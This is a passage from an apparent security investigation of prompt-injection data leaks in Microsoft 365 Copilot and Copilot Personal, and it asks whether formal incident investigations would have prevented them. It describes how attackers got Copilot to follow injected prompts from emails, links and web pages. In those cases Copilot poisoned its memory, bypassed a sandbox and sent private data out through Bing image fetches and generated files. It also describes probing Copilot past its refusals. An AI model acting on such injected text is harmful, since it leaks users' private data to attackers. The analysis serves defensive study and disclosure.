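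*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, is the fullest press account of ReLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) matches each fix to the exit it closed. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a BleepingComputer report, lists the same three fix dates. All these accounts are based on findings that Simonovich published for Cato on 3 December, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

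The repair times show no clear trend. Microsoft took 135 days to fix Reprompt and 230 to 260 to fix CoSnitch, compared with 90 to 150 for EchoLeak. Of the three ReLeak flaws, the code flaw took 28 to 50 days to fix and the other two took 83 to 109. These are ranges because the press accounts don't give the day Cato reported each flaw.

### Links that contain a prompt

Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, so they are weaker evidence about the design of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both attacks began with a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. Such a link can contain a prompt, so the user doesn't have to type it. The attacker wrote the prompt, and when the victim clicked the link, Copilot followed the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) notes that other companies had already described this feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

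The attacker extracted the data by using Copilot's ability to open web pages. In a prompt, the attacker told Copilot to add personal information to a web address on the attacker's server and then visit that address. Copilot's safeguard could remove sensitive information from such a request, but it covered only the first request. In a test, Copilot removed a planted phrase from its first request but left it in the second. Varonis suspects Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

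The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new instruction, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed everything the attacker meant to steal. The exchange could continue after the victim closed the page.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how researchers questioned Copilot about its own design. They asked why a prompt in a link could not run automatically, then followed up on each refusal. Copilot eventually mentioned an undocumented setting that made the prompt run as soon as the page opened. If the victim had connected services such as Gmail or Google Drive, the prompt could search those too.

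In CoSnitch, a web page with hidden instructions could also make Copilot save an attacker's text in its memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. Copilot would then use that text in later conversations until the user deleted it, even if the user changed their password. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email before the text in it could have any effect.

Varonis describes CoSnitch as a way to take data "from enterprises," but the United Nations University says it affected only Copilot Personal. Both may be true, since employees sometimes use personal AI assistants for work. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that nobody outside the company knows how.

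### SearchLeak's early image

SearchLeak is closer to EchoLeak because it affected the business product and used an image to get data out. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), written for Varonis, explains the attack. Suppose Dana clicks a link that opens Copilot's company search with an attacker's prompt already in it. Copilot searches her mailbox and puts what it finds, such as an email subject line containing a login code, into the address of an image.

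To prevent this, Microsoft had Copilot mark its finished answer so that the browser would show any image code as plain text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and requested the image before the marking was added. The page's content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose server then contacted the attacker's.

For EchoLeak, the draft suggests checking addresses after the page has worked out where they point. That would have helped here only if the check ran before the browser sent its request. Taler recommends cleaning each part of an answer as the page displays it.

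SearchLeak also reopened the dispute over scoring. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5 because the victim had to click, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, judging that no user interaction was needed. Microsoft's judgment is better, since the attack began with a click.

According to Taler, Microsoft nevertheless rated the flaw critical on its own severity scale. Microsoft's rules for AI give a lower rating to leaks that need a click, which was the basis for the draft's inference that the link version of EchoLeak might never have received a CVE. The SearchLeak rating makes that inference doubtful, since Microsoft may have changed those rules or may apply them less strictly than they are written.

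### ReLeak's three exits

ReLeak began as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieved when an employee asked an ordinary question. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against injected prompts stopped none of the three attack chains.

One chain again used an image that the browser loaded automatically and a Bing server that passed the data on. Another used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The email made Copilot save a file containing a link with the stolen data in its address, and Microsoft's servers contacted that address while processing the file in OneDrive or SharePoint, even if nobody opened it. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, so an investigator who checked only the requests made during the conversation would miss the theft.

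The remaining chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should limit the harm they can do. Antipov notes that Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. Cato's researchers bypassed this restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

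In EchoLeak, the allowlist worked as written but was too broad. In this case, a control did not work as documented. Investigators would treat the two flaws differently, because a design review might catch an overly broad rule, but only testing would reveal that a sandbox leaks.

The code flaw's CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. One change would produce exactly these figures for a flaw with changed scope and a high loss of confidentiality as its only harm. If the scorer first entered "required" for user interaction and later "none", the calculations would be:

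1.08 × (4.0 + 2.8) = 7.34, which rounds up to 7.4

1.08 × (4.0 + 3.9) = 8.53, which rounds up to 8.6

Other combinations could give the same scores, so this is only an inference. If it is right, the scorer was unsure whether asking Copilot a question counts as user interaction, and made the same decision Microsoft had made for EchoLeak.

ReLeak supports the draft's preference for limiting outside text rather than closing exits one by one. If Microsoft had closed every exit that Aim described in 2025, the file and code chains would still have worked, because they used neither the Copilot page's images nor its allowlist. A rule that kept outside text from steering how Copilot used internal data would probably have blocked all three (inferred).

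### Which design factors came back?

The table compares the later leaks with the draft's six design factors. "Similar" means the details differed but the underlying weakness was much the same. Entries not marked unknown are inferred from the finders' descriptions and press accounts.

| Design factor in EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | ReLeak, images | ReLeak, files | ReLeak, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
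| Outside text and private data in one context | Similar | Similar | Similar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier as the first barrier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter that missed some written forms | Similar | Similar | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Images that load automatically | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Allowed domain that fetches outside addresses | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
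| Retrieved text that influences the sources shown | No | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Mixing outside text with private data is the only weakness that appears in every column, and it takes a different form in half of the leaks. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived as Dana's own prompt, so a system that labeled only emails and documents as untrusted would have accepted it. The draft recommends recording which text in the context came from outside the company. That record would need to include prompts supplied by a link.

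The draft's limit on displaying addresses that the model wrote would have stopped ReLeak's image, but not a link inside a saved file or a program that made its own connection. The limit was too narrow because the draft assumed that data would leave through the displayed answer.

None of the accounts describes another attack that used the less common form of Markdown, so Microsoft may have closed that gap permanently. But Reprompt and SearchLeak, like EchoLeak, exploited incomplete checks. In Reprompt, Copilot checked the first web request but not the second, and in SearchLeak it checked the finished answer but not the unfinished one.

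### From Teams to Bing

The data in EchoLeak left through a Teams service, but the allowlist that Ravia reproduced also included Bing, so readers of the write-up could see from June 2025 that Copilot's page would load images from there. A year later, Varonis used Bing for SearchLeak. Bing's image search accepts a picture's address, and a Bing server fetches the picture to analyze it. That summer, Cato reported its own attack chain through Bing.

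The draft recommends that Microsoft find such server-side fetches on allowed domains and move them off the allowlist. Bing's image search would have been easy to find because it is designed to fetch outside images. Moving it would have closed SearchLeak's exfiltration route and probably ReLeak's too. However, Antipov describes ReLeak's route only as Bing's search infrastructure, so Cato may have used a different function.

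The draft dates from after the leaks, so this recommendation shows no foresight. Taler had already advised security teams to look for allowed domains that fetch addresses supplied by users. Reddy and Gujral had advised even earlier, in 2025, that exact addresses be allowed instead of whole domains. Their advice would probably have excluded Bing's image search, unless Copilot's page needed it. Only Microsoft could have acted on either piece of advice, since customers don't control the page's allowlist.

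Bing could still be used to get data out after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026, and Cato began reporting ReLeak to Microsoft on 29 July. Taler writes that SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. For example, Microsoft may have neutralized images earlier but left Bing's image search reachable, or closed the function that Varonis used but missed another.

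Microsoft may have faced the same choice after EchoLeak, when closing the Teams service was enough to stop the attack that Aim had demonstrated. In Ravia's copy of the allowlist, 14 of the 29 entries appear twice. The repeats do no harm, but they suggest that Microsoft combined lists from more than one source, and perhaps that nobody had reviewed the whole result.

Alternatively, Microsoft may have checked Bing after EchoLeak and decided that its image search was safe because Copilot's filter should have stopped any dangerous image first. In that case, only the instruction to move such functions would have helped, not a recommendation to look for them. Records of the repair could show whether anyone examined Bing and what they concluded.

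The draft findings on this point are:

- **Established:** Bing was on the allowlist in Ravia's write-up, and Varonis later used a server-side fetch by Bing to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.
- **Inferred:** Microsoft's repair of SearchLeak left at least one way for data to leave through Bing.
- **Unknown:** Whether the Bing exit already worked in January 2025, and whether Microsoft examined the other allowed domains after EchoLeak.

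Even a perfect check of the allowlist would have covered only two of the six later chains. ReLeak's file chain used document processing on Microsoft's servers, where the page's allowlist does not apply. ReLeak's code chain connected directly, and Reprompt and CoSnitch used Copilot's own web requests. A better recommendation would cover anything that might contact an address written by the model, including browsers, preview services, file processors and programs. Checking all of these would take far more work, and Microsoft would have to repeat it whenever it gave Copilot a new ability.

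### Other explanations for the repeated leaks

The leaks may reflect a problem with AI assistants in general more than with Microsoft. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence and can send data out. Any product with all three is open to this kind of theft. Microsoft's competitors sell such products too, and Varonis has published a one-click leak from an assistant made by Atlassian, another business software company. Without a comparison of similar products over the same period, six chains in Copilot can't show that Microsoft's safeguards were worse than its competitors'.

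New features explain part of the pattern. Antipov writes that Copilot's newer abilities as an agent increased the number of possible exits, and ReLeak's file and code chains fit that description. An investigation in 2025 could hardly have examined these two exits if they did not exist yet, but it is unknown when they became usable. Faisal also includes images among Copilot's added abilities, but new features don't explain that exit because EchoLeak had already used an image.

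Researchers also tend to search where they or others have found something before. All six chains came from two teams. Cato's team had found EchoLeak, and Varonis used links containing prompts in all three of its attacks. The six leaks are therefore not independent evidence of weakness, and a less closely examined product might look safer than it is.

Searching for flaws also takes less effort now. Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. The number of flaws found in Microsoft's other products has risen sharply. *Microsoft Fixes 1411 Security Vulnerabilities And 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Nair, 2026) gives a total of 1,411 for October 2026 alone, while STAR Labs listed 72 for June 2025. The two sources may use different counting methods, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

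On 17 September 2026, the day it fixed ReLeak's code flaw, Microsoft announced fixes for 18 flaws in its cloud services, according to *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. Seven had the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. With so many flaws being fixed across these services, a few more leaks from Copilot would be expected even if its design had improved.

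The finders have commercial reasons to present the leaks as a pattern. Cato and Varonis both sell products for protecting companies that use AI, and Varonis ends its articles on Reprompt and CoSnitch by offering a demonstration. Faisal quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed all six chains, so there is little doubt that the flaws were real. But how much progress has been made is a matter of judgment, and Cato is not the best judge because it sells a remedy.

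On a more favorable reading, the system for reporting flaws worked. In every case, researchers told Microsoft privately and published after the fix. Nobody has found evidence of a real attack, but Varonis and Cato can see little beyond their own tests and customers, as was true of Aim in 2025. The summary above Faisal's article attributes to Microsoft the assurance that no customers were affected, but the article itself attributes it only to Cato. It is unknown whether Microsoft searched its logs for any of these attacks.

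### Could an investigation have prevented them?

An investigation of EchoLeak would have come too late for some of these leaks. If it had begun when Microsoft published the EchoLeak advisory and taken about seven months, like the Cyber Safety Review Board's review, it would have ended in January 2026. Varonis had already reported Reprompt and CoSnitch by then. If the investigation had taken the twelve months that international aviation rules suggest, the report would have appeared in June 2026, the month Varonis published SearchLeak.

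Of the later leaks, an investigation would have had the best chance of preventing ReLeak. But the investigators would have had to notice Bing or recommend a check broad enough to include it, and Microsoft would have had to accept the recommendation and carry it out by late July 2026. Microsoft might have carried it out only in part, just as it adopted only part of the board's recommendation on publishing cloud flaws. The public evidence can't support the 66 percent likelihood that the ATSB requires, so the draft doesn't list the missing investigation as a contributing factor in any later leak.

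ReLeak shows that an outsider's email could still direct Copilot's use of company data more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Whatever Microsoft learned in 2025 was not enough to prevent this, but outsiders cannot tell why from the later leaks. Microsoft may have understood the problem but found no solution that customers would tolerate, it may have postponed a solution it had, or it may have treated EchoLeak as a set of separate gaps and closed each one. More research would help in the first case. The second calls for a change in how Microsoft sets priorities, and the third for a change in how it reviews repairs.

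Failed attacks would be useful evidence too, because researchers usually publish only attacks that work. Cato's AI agents analyzed Copilot's refusals, so Cato probably has records of many failed attempts. If it published the success rate and repeated the same tests each year, along with some new ones, outsiders could see whether Copilot was becoming harder to attack.

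## Which lessons does each form keep, and which does it lose?

An investigation of EchoLeak might not have prevented the later leaks, so the case for one depends on what readers would learn from it that they can't learn from Microsoft's advisory. The table compares the advisory with the draft investigation on eight lessons. "Kept" means a reader can learn the lesson from the document alone. "Compressed" means the document contains only part of the lesson, such as a code or a hint, and "lost" means the lesson is missing.

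| Lesson | Microsoft's advisory | Draft investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is fixed | Kept: customers have nothing to do | Kept, but many months later |
| How severe it was | Kept: 9.3 out of 10 | Compressed: describes the possible harm but gives no score for ranking |
| Whom to credit | Kept: Aim Labs and, it seems, a Microsoft researcher | Compressed: names organizations, while aviation's rules keep out the names of people involved |
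| Which boundary failed | Compressed: one letter in the CVSS entry | Kept: an outsider's text steered the use of internal data |
| Why the barriers failed together | Lost | Kept for the technical causes; Microsoft's reasons are unknown |
| What earlier warnings existed | Lost | Kept for published warnings; internal ones are unknown |
| What other builders should change | Compressed: a weakness class that suggests only part of the repair | Kept: recommendations addressed to named groups |
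| How sure anyone is that no data left | Compressed: "Exploited: No" | Kept: no known victim, and an unknown amount of searching |

### The boundary that failed

The advisory records the failed boundary only as the scope value in its CVSS entry, and that value is disputed. Ravia explains in one sentence that an email from outside an organization should not be able to draw on data from inside it. The advisory had room for a sentence that short, but Microsoft had no field for it.

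This makes similar flaws harder to find. For each CVE record, GCVE lists related flaws that a program finds by comparing descriptions. GCVE warns that nobody has measured the method's accuracy. Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak follows a template, so the list will probably contain flaws that Microsoft described in similar words, whether or not they crossed a similar boundary (inferred).

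### Several flaws under one number

Microsoft gave the whole EchoLeak chain one CVE number, with one affected product and one weakness class. Ravia mentions that Aim found vulnerabilities besides the three in the main chain. The Teams and SharePoint functions worked as Microsoft intended, so the CVE record lists neither. An engineer who searched for past problems with Teams would not find EchoLeak, although the stolen data would have left through a Teams server.

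With ReLeak, Microsoft did the opposite and gave each of the three chains its own CVE number. That makes the separate exits easier to see, but a reader could miss that all three began with an outsider's email steering Copilot. A CVE record can describe a part that broke, but it has no standard place to explain that several tolerable weaknesses became dangerous together.

### How sure anyone is that no data left

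EchoLeak is not known to have harmed any customer. The advisory records this only as "No" in the field for exploitation, with no explanation of who looked or where. CVSS has a field for confidence that the flaw exists, which Microsoft set to "confirmed", but it has no field for confidence that nobody exploited the flaw.

GCVE handles this better in a feature that lets users report what they have seen. It defines "not exploited" to mean that the user who filed the report did not observe any exploitation, so a reader knows whose evidence to ask about. Microsoft could adopt similar wording and add which logs it searched.

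### The case for the advisory

The advisory's clearest advantage is speed, since an investigation would have taken many months. According to the timestamps in GCVE's copy of the CVE record, Microsoft published it at 13:22 UTC on 11 June 2025, and the National Vulnerability Database had its own entry less than an hour later.

The advisory also suits a company that has to check thousands of flaws. Every record has the same fields, so software can sort and exchange records without a person reading each one. Red Hat, which sells Linux software, has a machine-readable statement that CVE-2025-32711 does not affect its product, so a scanning program can dismiss the flaw automatically.

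GCVE counted 4,921 of these records from Microsoft in 180 days, or about 27 a day, and gave them a B, with 82 points out of 100. With so many records, the grading is presumably automatic. A program can easily check that a field is filled in, but it can't easily tell whether the entry helps anyone. EchoLeak's version field is filled in with a dash, which led two databases to give customers wrong information.

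Advisories also publicly credit the people who find flaws. If the only official document were a report that named no individuals, some researchers would have less reason to go to the vendor first.

Finally, an advisory accounts for the attacker, because several CVSS judgments concern what an attacker needs. The ATSB's five levels, which come from transport, don't include an opponent who tries another route when blocked. An investigator who overlooked that possibility might recommend closing the Teams service and consider the problem solved.

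These are good reasons to keep publishing advisories, but none of them helps with the lower five rows of the table.

### How organizations learn from security incidents

Those rows matter more because research suggests that companies often don't learn the same lessons from their own reviews. *Learning from cyber security incidents* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2023) screened 3,986 papers and found 30 that examined how organizations learn after an incident. Those studies described shallow analysis of causes and little effort to make sure anyone applied the lessons. None reported an organization checking whether its changes had reduced later incidents. Many were case studies of one or a few organizations, and most were five to ten years old, so current practice may be better.

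The review distinguishes single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, a company finds that an unpatched program let an attacker in, and it installs the patch. In double-loop learning, it also asks why nobody had installed the patch in time. For EchoLeak, single-loop learning would mean closing the Teams service that contacted Aim's server. Double-loop learning would also mean asking how such a service got onto Copilot's allowlist, which might have led someone to examine Bing.

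The same researchers then interviewed 34 mostly senior security practitioners at organizations with more than 250 employees and operations in the UK. Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2024), in *I don't think we're there yet*, report that none of these organizations had deliberately assessed how well it learned from incidents. Many practitioners pointed instead to the absence of repeat incidents. This is a weak test. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak would pass it, because none of the later leaks is known to have used the Teams service, but data could still leave through Bing a year later.

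The interviews also describe the position of Copilot's customers. All the organizations had contracts that required suppliers to report security incidents, but practitioners complained that suppliers disclosed little, and one sometimes learned of incidents from the press. A company in that position can't do its own double-loop learning about the product, because the supplier has the evidence.

Publishing an investigation would help only if people wanted to read it. The practitioners admitted feeling less urgency about incidents at other organizations, and one said that people in Germany don't experience an incident in Spain in the same way. The developer of a rival assistant might read about EchoLeak and conclude that it was only Microsoft's problem.

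### Fear of lawsuits

More than half of the 34 practitioners said fear of legal or regulatory consequences significantly affected how deeply they investigated and what they did afterwards. One said litigation had "the most chilling effect" on learning.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem through 69 interviews, including 28 with lawyers and 20 with technical specialists who respond to break-ins. In the United States, a company's opponents in a lawsuit can often demand its documents, so companies have lawyers direct the technical investigation, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings confidential. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to protect findings in this way.

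Most of the lawyers interviewed discouraged formal reports. One had used written reports in about 75 percent of cases before a court ruling on a breach at the bank Capital One, but avoided them in more than 75 percent of cases afterwards. Most of the lawyers also preferred to give recommendations orally or in slides, because a written recommendation implies that the company could have prevented the breach. A technical investigator described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable."

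The interviews show what lawyers advise, but they can't show how many later breaches resulted from that advice. Woods and colleagues did not trust participants to judge this, partly because people have a reason not to blame their own profession. Some participants also thought that oral advice worked just as well.

Woods and colleagues discuss two remedies. Lawmakers could protect the findings of security investigations from use in court, or governments could pay for investigations, as the United States does for transport accidents through its National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The first remedy would deprive customers of evidence for claims against a company that had mismanaged their data. Aviation's compromise is narrower. It protects interview statements and cockpit recordings, but investigators still publish the facts they establish.

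This objection is also weaker for a near miss. A company with no known victims has fewer people who could sue it, so EchoLeak should be easier to write about than a real theft (inferred). Microsoft might still worry that a frank account would help a regulator or the victims of a later leak.

### Judging by the outcome

Investigators know the outcome of an incident, and this can distort their judgment. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested this effect with 212 people, including members of the public, healthcare staff and experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The researchers kept the events the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died.

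| Average response | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility, from 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Importance of investigating, from 1 to 5 | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Punitive share of chosen recommendations | 5% | 6% | 8% |

The effect on responsibility was small, about a quarter of a point between the mildest and worst outcomes. Experts showed less of this bias than other participants, but they still showed some.

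For EchoLeak, the larger effect, on people's wish to investigate, matters more. The known outcome was harmless, so readers are more likely to dismiss the event than to judge Microsoft too harshly. The literature review found the same tendency in organizations, which usually reserved formal learning for major incidents. Aviation counters this tendency by requiring investigations of serious incidents even when everyone lands safely.

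Hindsight bias, a related problem, makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. Participants in the experiment rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever the outcome. That fits hindsight bias but doesn't establish it, because nobody judged the same situations without knowing that something had gone wrong. An EchoLeak investigator could test for it by giving security staff a mixed set of Microsoft's old vulnerability reports, without naming EchoLeak, and asking which ones they would have treated as urgent.

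### Finding what the method looks for

Safety researchers say that what you look for is what you find. An investigator whose method has a heading for management will tend to find management failures. For EchoLeak, an investigator using the ATSB's levels would look at Microsoft's organization, while one using the framework by Ezell and colleagues would look mainly at the agent.

Even people using the same method disagree. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 safety practitioners analyzed a 2018 crash that killed a pedestrian and involved an automated Uber test car. The researchers trained them in three methods, gave them the contributing factors and asked them to assign each one to a part of the system. Depending on the method, they also had to classify the factors or draw links between them. The practitioners repeated the exercise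 four weeks later.

The researchers compared ten of the practitioners with one another. A typical practitioner matched 57 percent of another's choices with CAST, which treats an accident as a failure of control, and 42 percent with each of the other two methods. When practitioners repeated their own analysis, the second matched only about 55 percent of the first, whichever method they used.

The conditions put the methods at a disadvantage, because most participants were new to them and had one hour for each. Real investigators have months and can argue with colleagues, but they must also find the contributing factors themselves, which leaves more room for disagreement. An earlier study summarized in the same paper compared four independent analyses of a South Korean ferry disaster. The causes identified overlapped by 65 percent among analyses using CAST and by 38 percent among those using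 AcciMap, one of the other two methods.

An investigation could deal with this openly by having two analysts sort the EchoLeak evidence separately, publishing both versions, and treating a factor as firm only if both analysts found it. Readers could then see, for example, that the finding on automatic images was firm, while the one on Microsoft's separate assessment of weaknesses depended on the analyst. Advisories have a milder form of the same problem, as the CVSS dispute between Microsoft and NIST shows.

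### Recommendations that nobody carries out

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them, so even a good recommendation has no effect unless someone acts on it. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analyzed the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the Federal Aviation Administration. The NTSB had marked nearly a quarter of those 1,396 as closed after unacceptable action or as replaced by a new recommendation following another crash. The US railroad regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

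Even a disaster doesn't guarantee quick action. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the NTSB took about a year to produce 75 findings and 50 recommendations. WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reports that six months later the NTSB's chair thought the country was "no closer" to dealing with many of the safety gaps.

The evidence from hospitals is more detailed. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, examined 55 investigations at a Swedish university hospital and asked managers about 254 of the recommendations. The managers reported action on 45 percent and no action on 33 percent, and didn't know about the rest. Staff turnover was one reason. A new chief medical officer had looked at only three of 29 earlier investigations before the researchers asked about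 them.

Recommendations that a department could carry out alone led to action in 82 of 175 cases, while those that required help from outside the hospital led to action in one of seven. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is discouraging for the EchoLeak draft, because several of its recommendations need cooperation between Copilot's developers and the groups that run Teams, SharePoint and Bing.

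Many recommendations are also weak to begin with. Patient safety researchers call a recommendation strong if it changes equipment or simplifies a process, and weak if it calls for more staff training. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examined 300 investigations and rated as strong only 6 percent of the measures they proposed. A review of similar research, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found that less than 7 percent were strong. The draft's limit on displaying addresses that the model wrote would count as strong because it changes the product.

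Public tracking is the best reply to this objection. Journalists could count the Federal Aviation Administration's failures because the NTSB publishes a catalog of its recommendations and what became of them. Wrigstad and colleagues found that the Swedish hospital had no proper system for recording such actions. Recommendations to Microsoft would have more effect if the company had to say publicly, by a fixed date, whether it accepted them.

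Microsoft may also have acted without being advised to. In 19 of 50 cases at the Swedish hospital, the event itself had prompted changes that the investigators had not recommended. If Microsoft made similar changes after EchoLeak, outsiders would not see them.

### Delay and cost

The Swedish investigations took between 12 and 150 hours of work each. They were far smaller than an air accident investigation, but even work on that scale would be impractical for every flaw. For the 4,921 records that Microsoft published in 180 days, the total would be:

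4,921 × 12 = 59,052 hours

4,921 × 150 = 738,150 hours

If one person works about 900 hours in half a year, this would occupy 66 to 820 people full time. More time doesn't necessarily lead to more change, since Wrigstad and colleagues found no clear connection between the length of an investigation and how many of its recommendations led to action.

The obvious answer is to investigate very few flaws. Investigators can also reduce the harm from delay by publishing their most pressing advice before they finish. In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 new recommendations, 14 of them urgent, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. In the summer of 2025, an EchoLeak investigator could have urgently recommended that Microsoft check every service on Copilot's allowlist, about a year before Varonis published its attack through Bing.

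### Help to attackers

A detailed report might help attackers as well as builders. Aim's write-up included a copy of the allowlist, so a criminal could have studied it and tried Bing before Varonis did.

Publishing after the fix, as Aim did, protects customers only from the attack that the vendor has fixed. An investigator could also hold back the allowlist until Microsoft had checked its other entries. However, this would have slowed an attacker only slightly, because anyone who used Copilot could probably read the allowlist in their own browser, which has to receive a page's content security policy in order to enforce it.

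The organizational findings carry less risk, because they give an attacker almost nothing to use.

### Could one document do both jobs?

Several kinds of document combine parts of an advisory with parts of an investigation. Aim's write-up and the case study by Reddy and Gujral cover EchoLeak, while three others are more general. The AI Incident Database collects public reports about harm or near harm from AI systems. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI, breaks each case into steps and labels them by technique. Researchers have also proposed standard AI flaw reports, forms that outsiders would use to describe a problem to a developer and to others with similar systems. The ratings for these three are inferred from their design.

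| Document | Lessons it covers well | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ravia's write-up | Credit, the boundary, the technical causes | Earlier warnings to Microsoft; advice that leads to Aim's own product |
| Reddy and Gujral's case study | The fix, the boundary, the technical causes, advice to builders | Microsoft's reasons; how sure anyone is that no data left |
| AI Incident Database entry | Links to public accounts of the event | Causes, unless a linked account explains them |
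| MITRE ATLAS case study | How the steps of the attack fit together | Earlier warnings, the vendor's decisions |
| Proposed AI flaw report | Severity, credit, a warning to similar products | Why the vendor's barriers failed, which the finder can't see |

Reddy and Gujral come closest to a combined document. They match each step of the attack to a category in two public lists of software risks and to US government security controls, so an engineer can look up the relevant safeguards. They handle the last row much less well. They write in their timeline that analyses on 12 June confirmed that no real attacks took place, but they cite only Aim, which could see little beyond its own tests.

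None of these documents draws on Microsoft's records, so none can completely fill the rows on warnings and causes. An advisory that waited for such evidence would come too late to be useful, and it would leave Microsoft to write the investigation.

The two documents could share one CVE number instead. A CVE record can change after publication, and someone could add a link to an investigation just as the CVE program added one to Aim's write-up. Meanwhile, Microsoft could cover more of the table on the first day with four short entries:

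- **Boundary crossed:** An outsider's email influenced how Copilot used the recipient's internal data (established).
- **Safeguards bypassed:** The injection classifier, the link filter and the allowlist (established).
- **Similar earlier report:** In February 2024, Microsoft received a demonstration of an email that made Copilot put private data into a link (established).
- **Search for earlier attacks:** The logs that Microsoft searched and the dates they covered (unknown).

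Microsoft's lawyers might object to the third entry for the reasons the lawyers gave in *Lessons Lost*. The first two entries would reveal only what Aim published the same day.

Someone would still have to choose which flaws deserve a full investigation. Aviation's approach suggests choosing them by potential harm rather than known harm. A flaw would qualify if it could have let an outsider take private data from a widely used AI product without the victim's cooperation. EchoLeak and the three ReLeak chains would qualify, but nearly all of Microsoft's other records would not.
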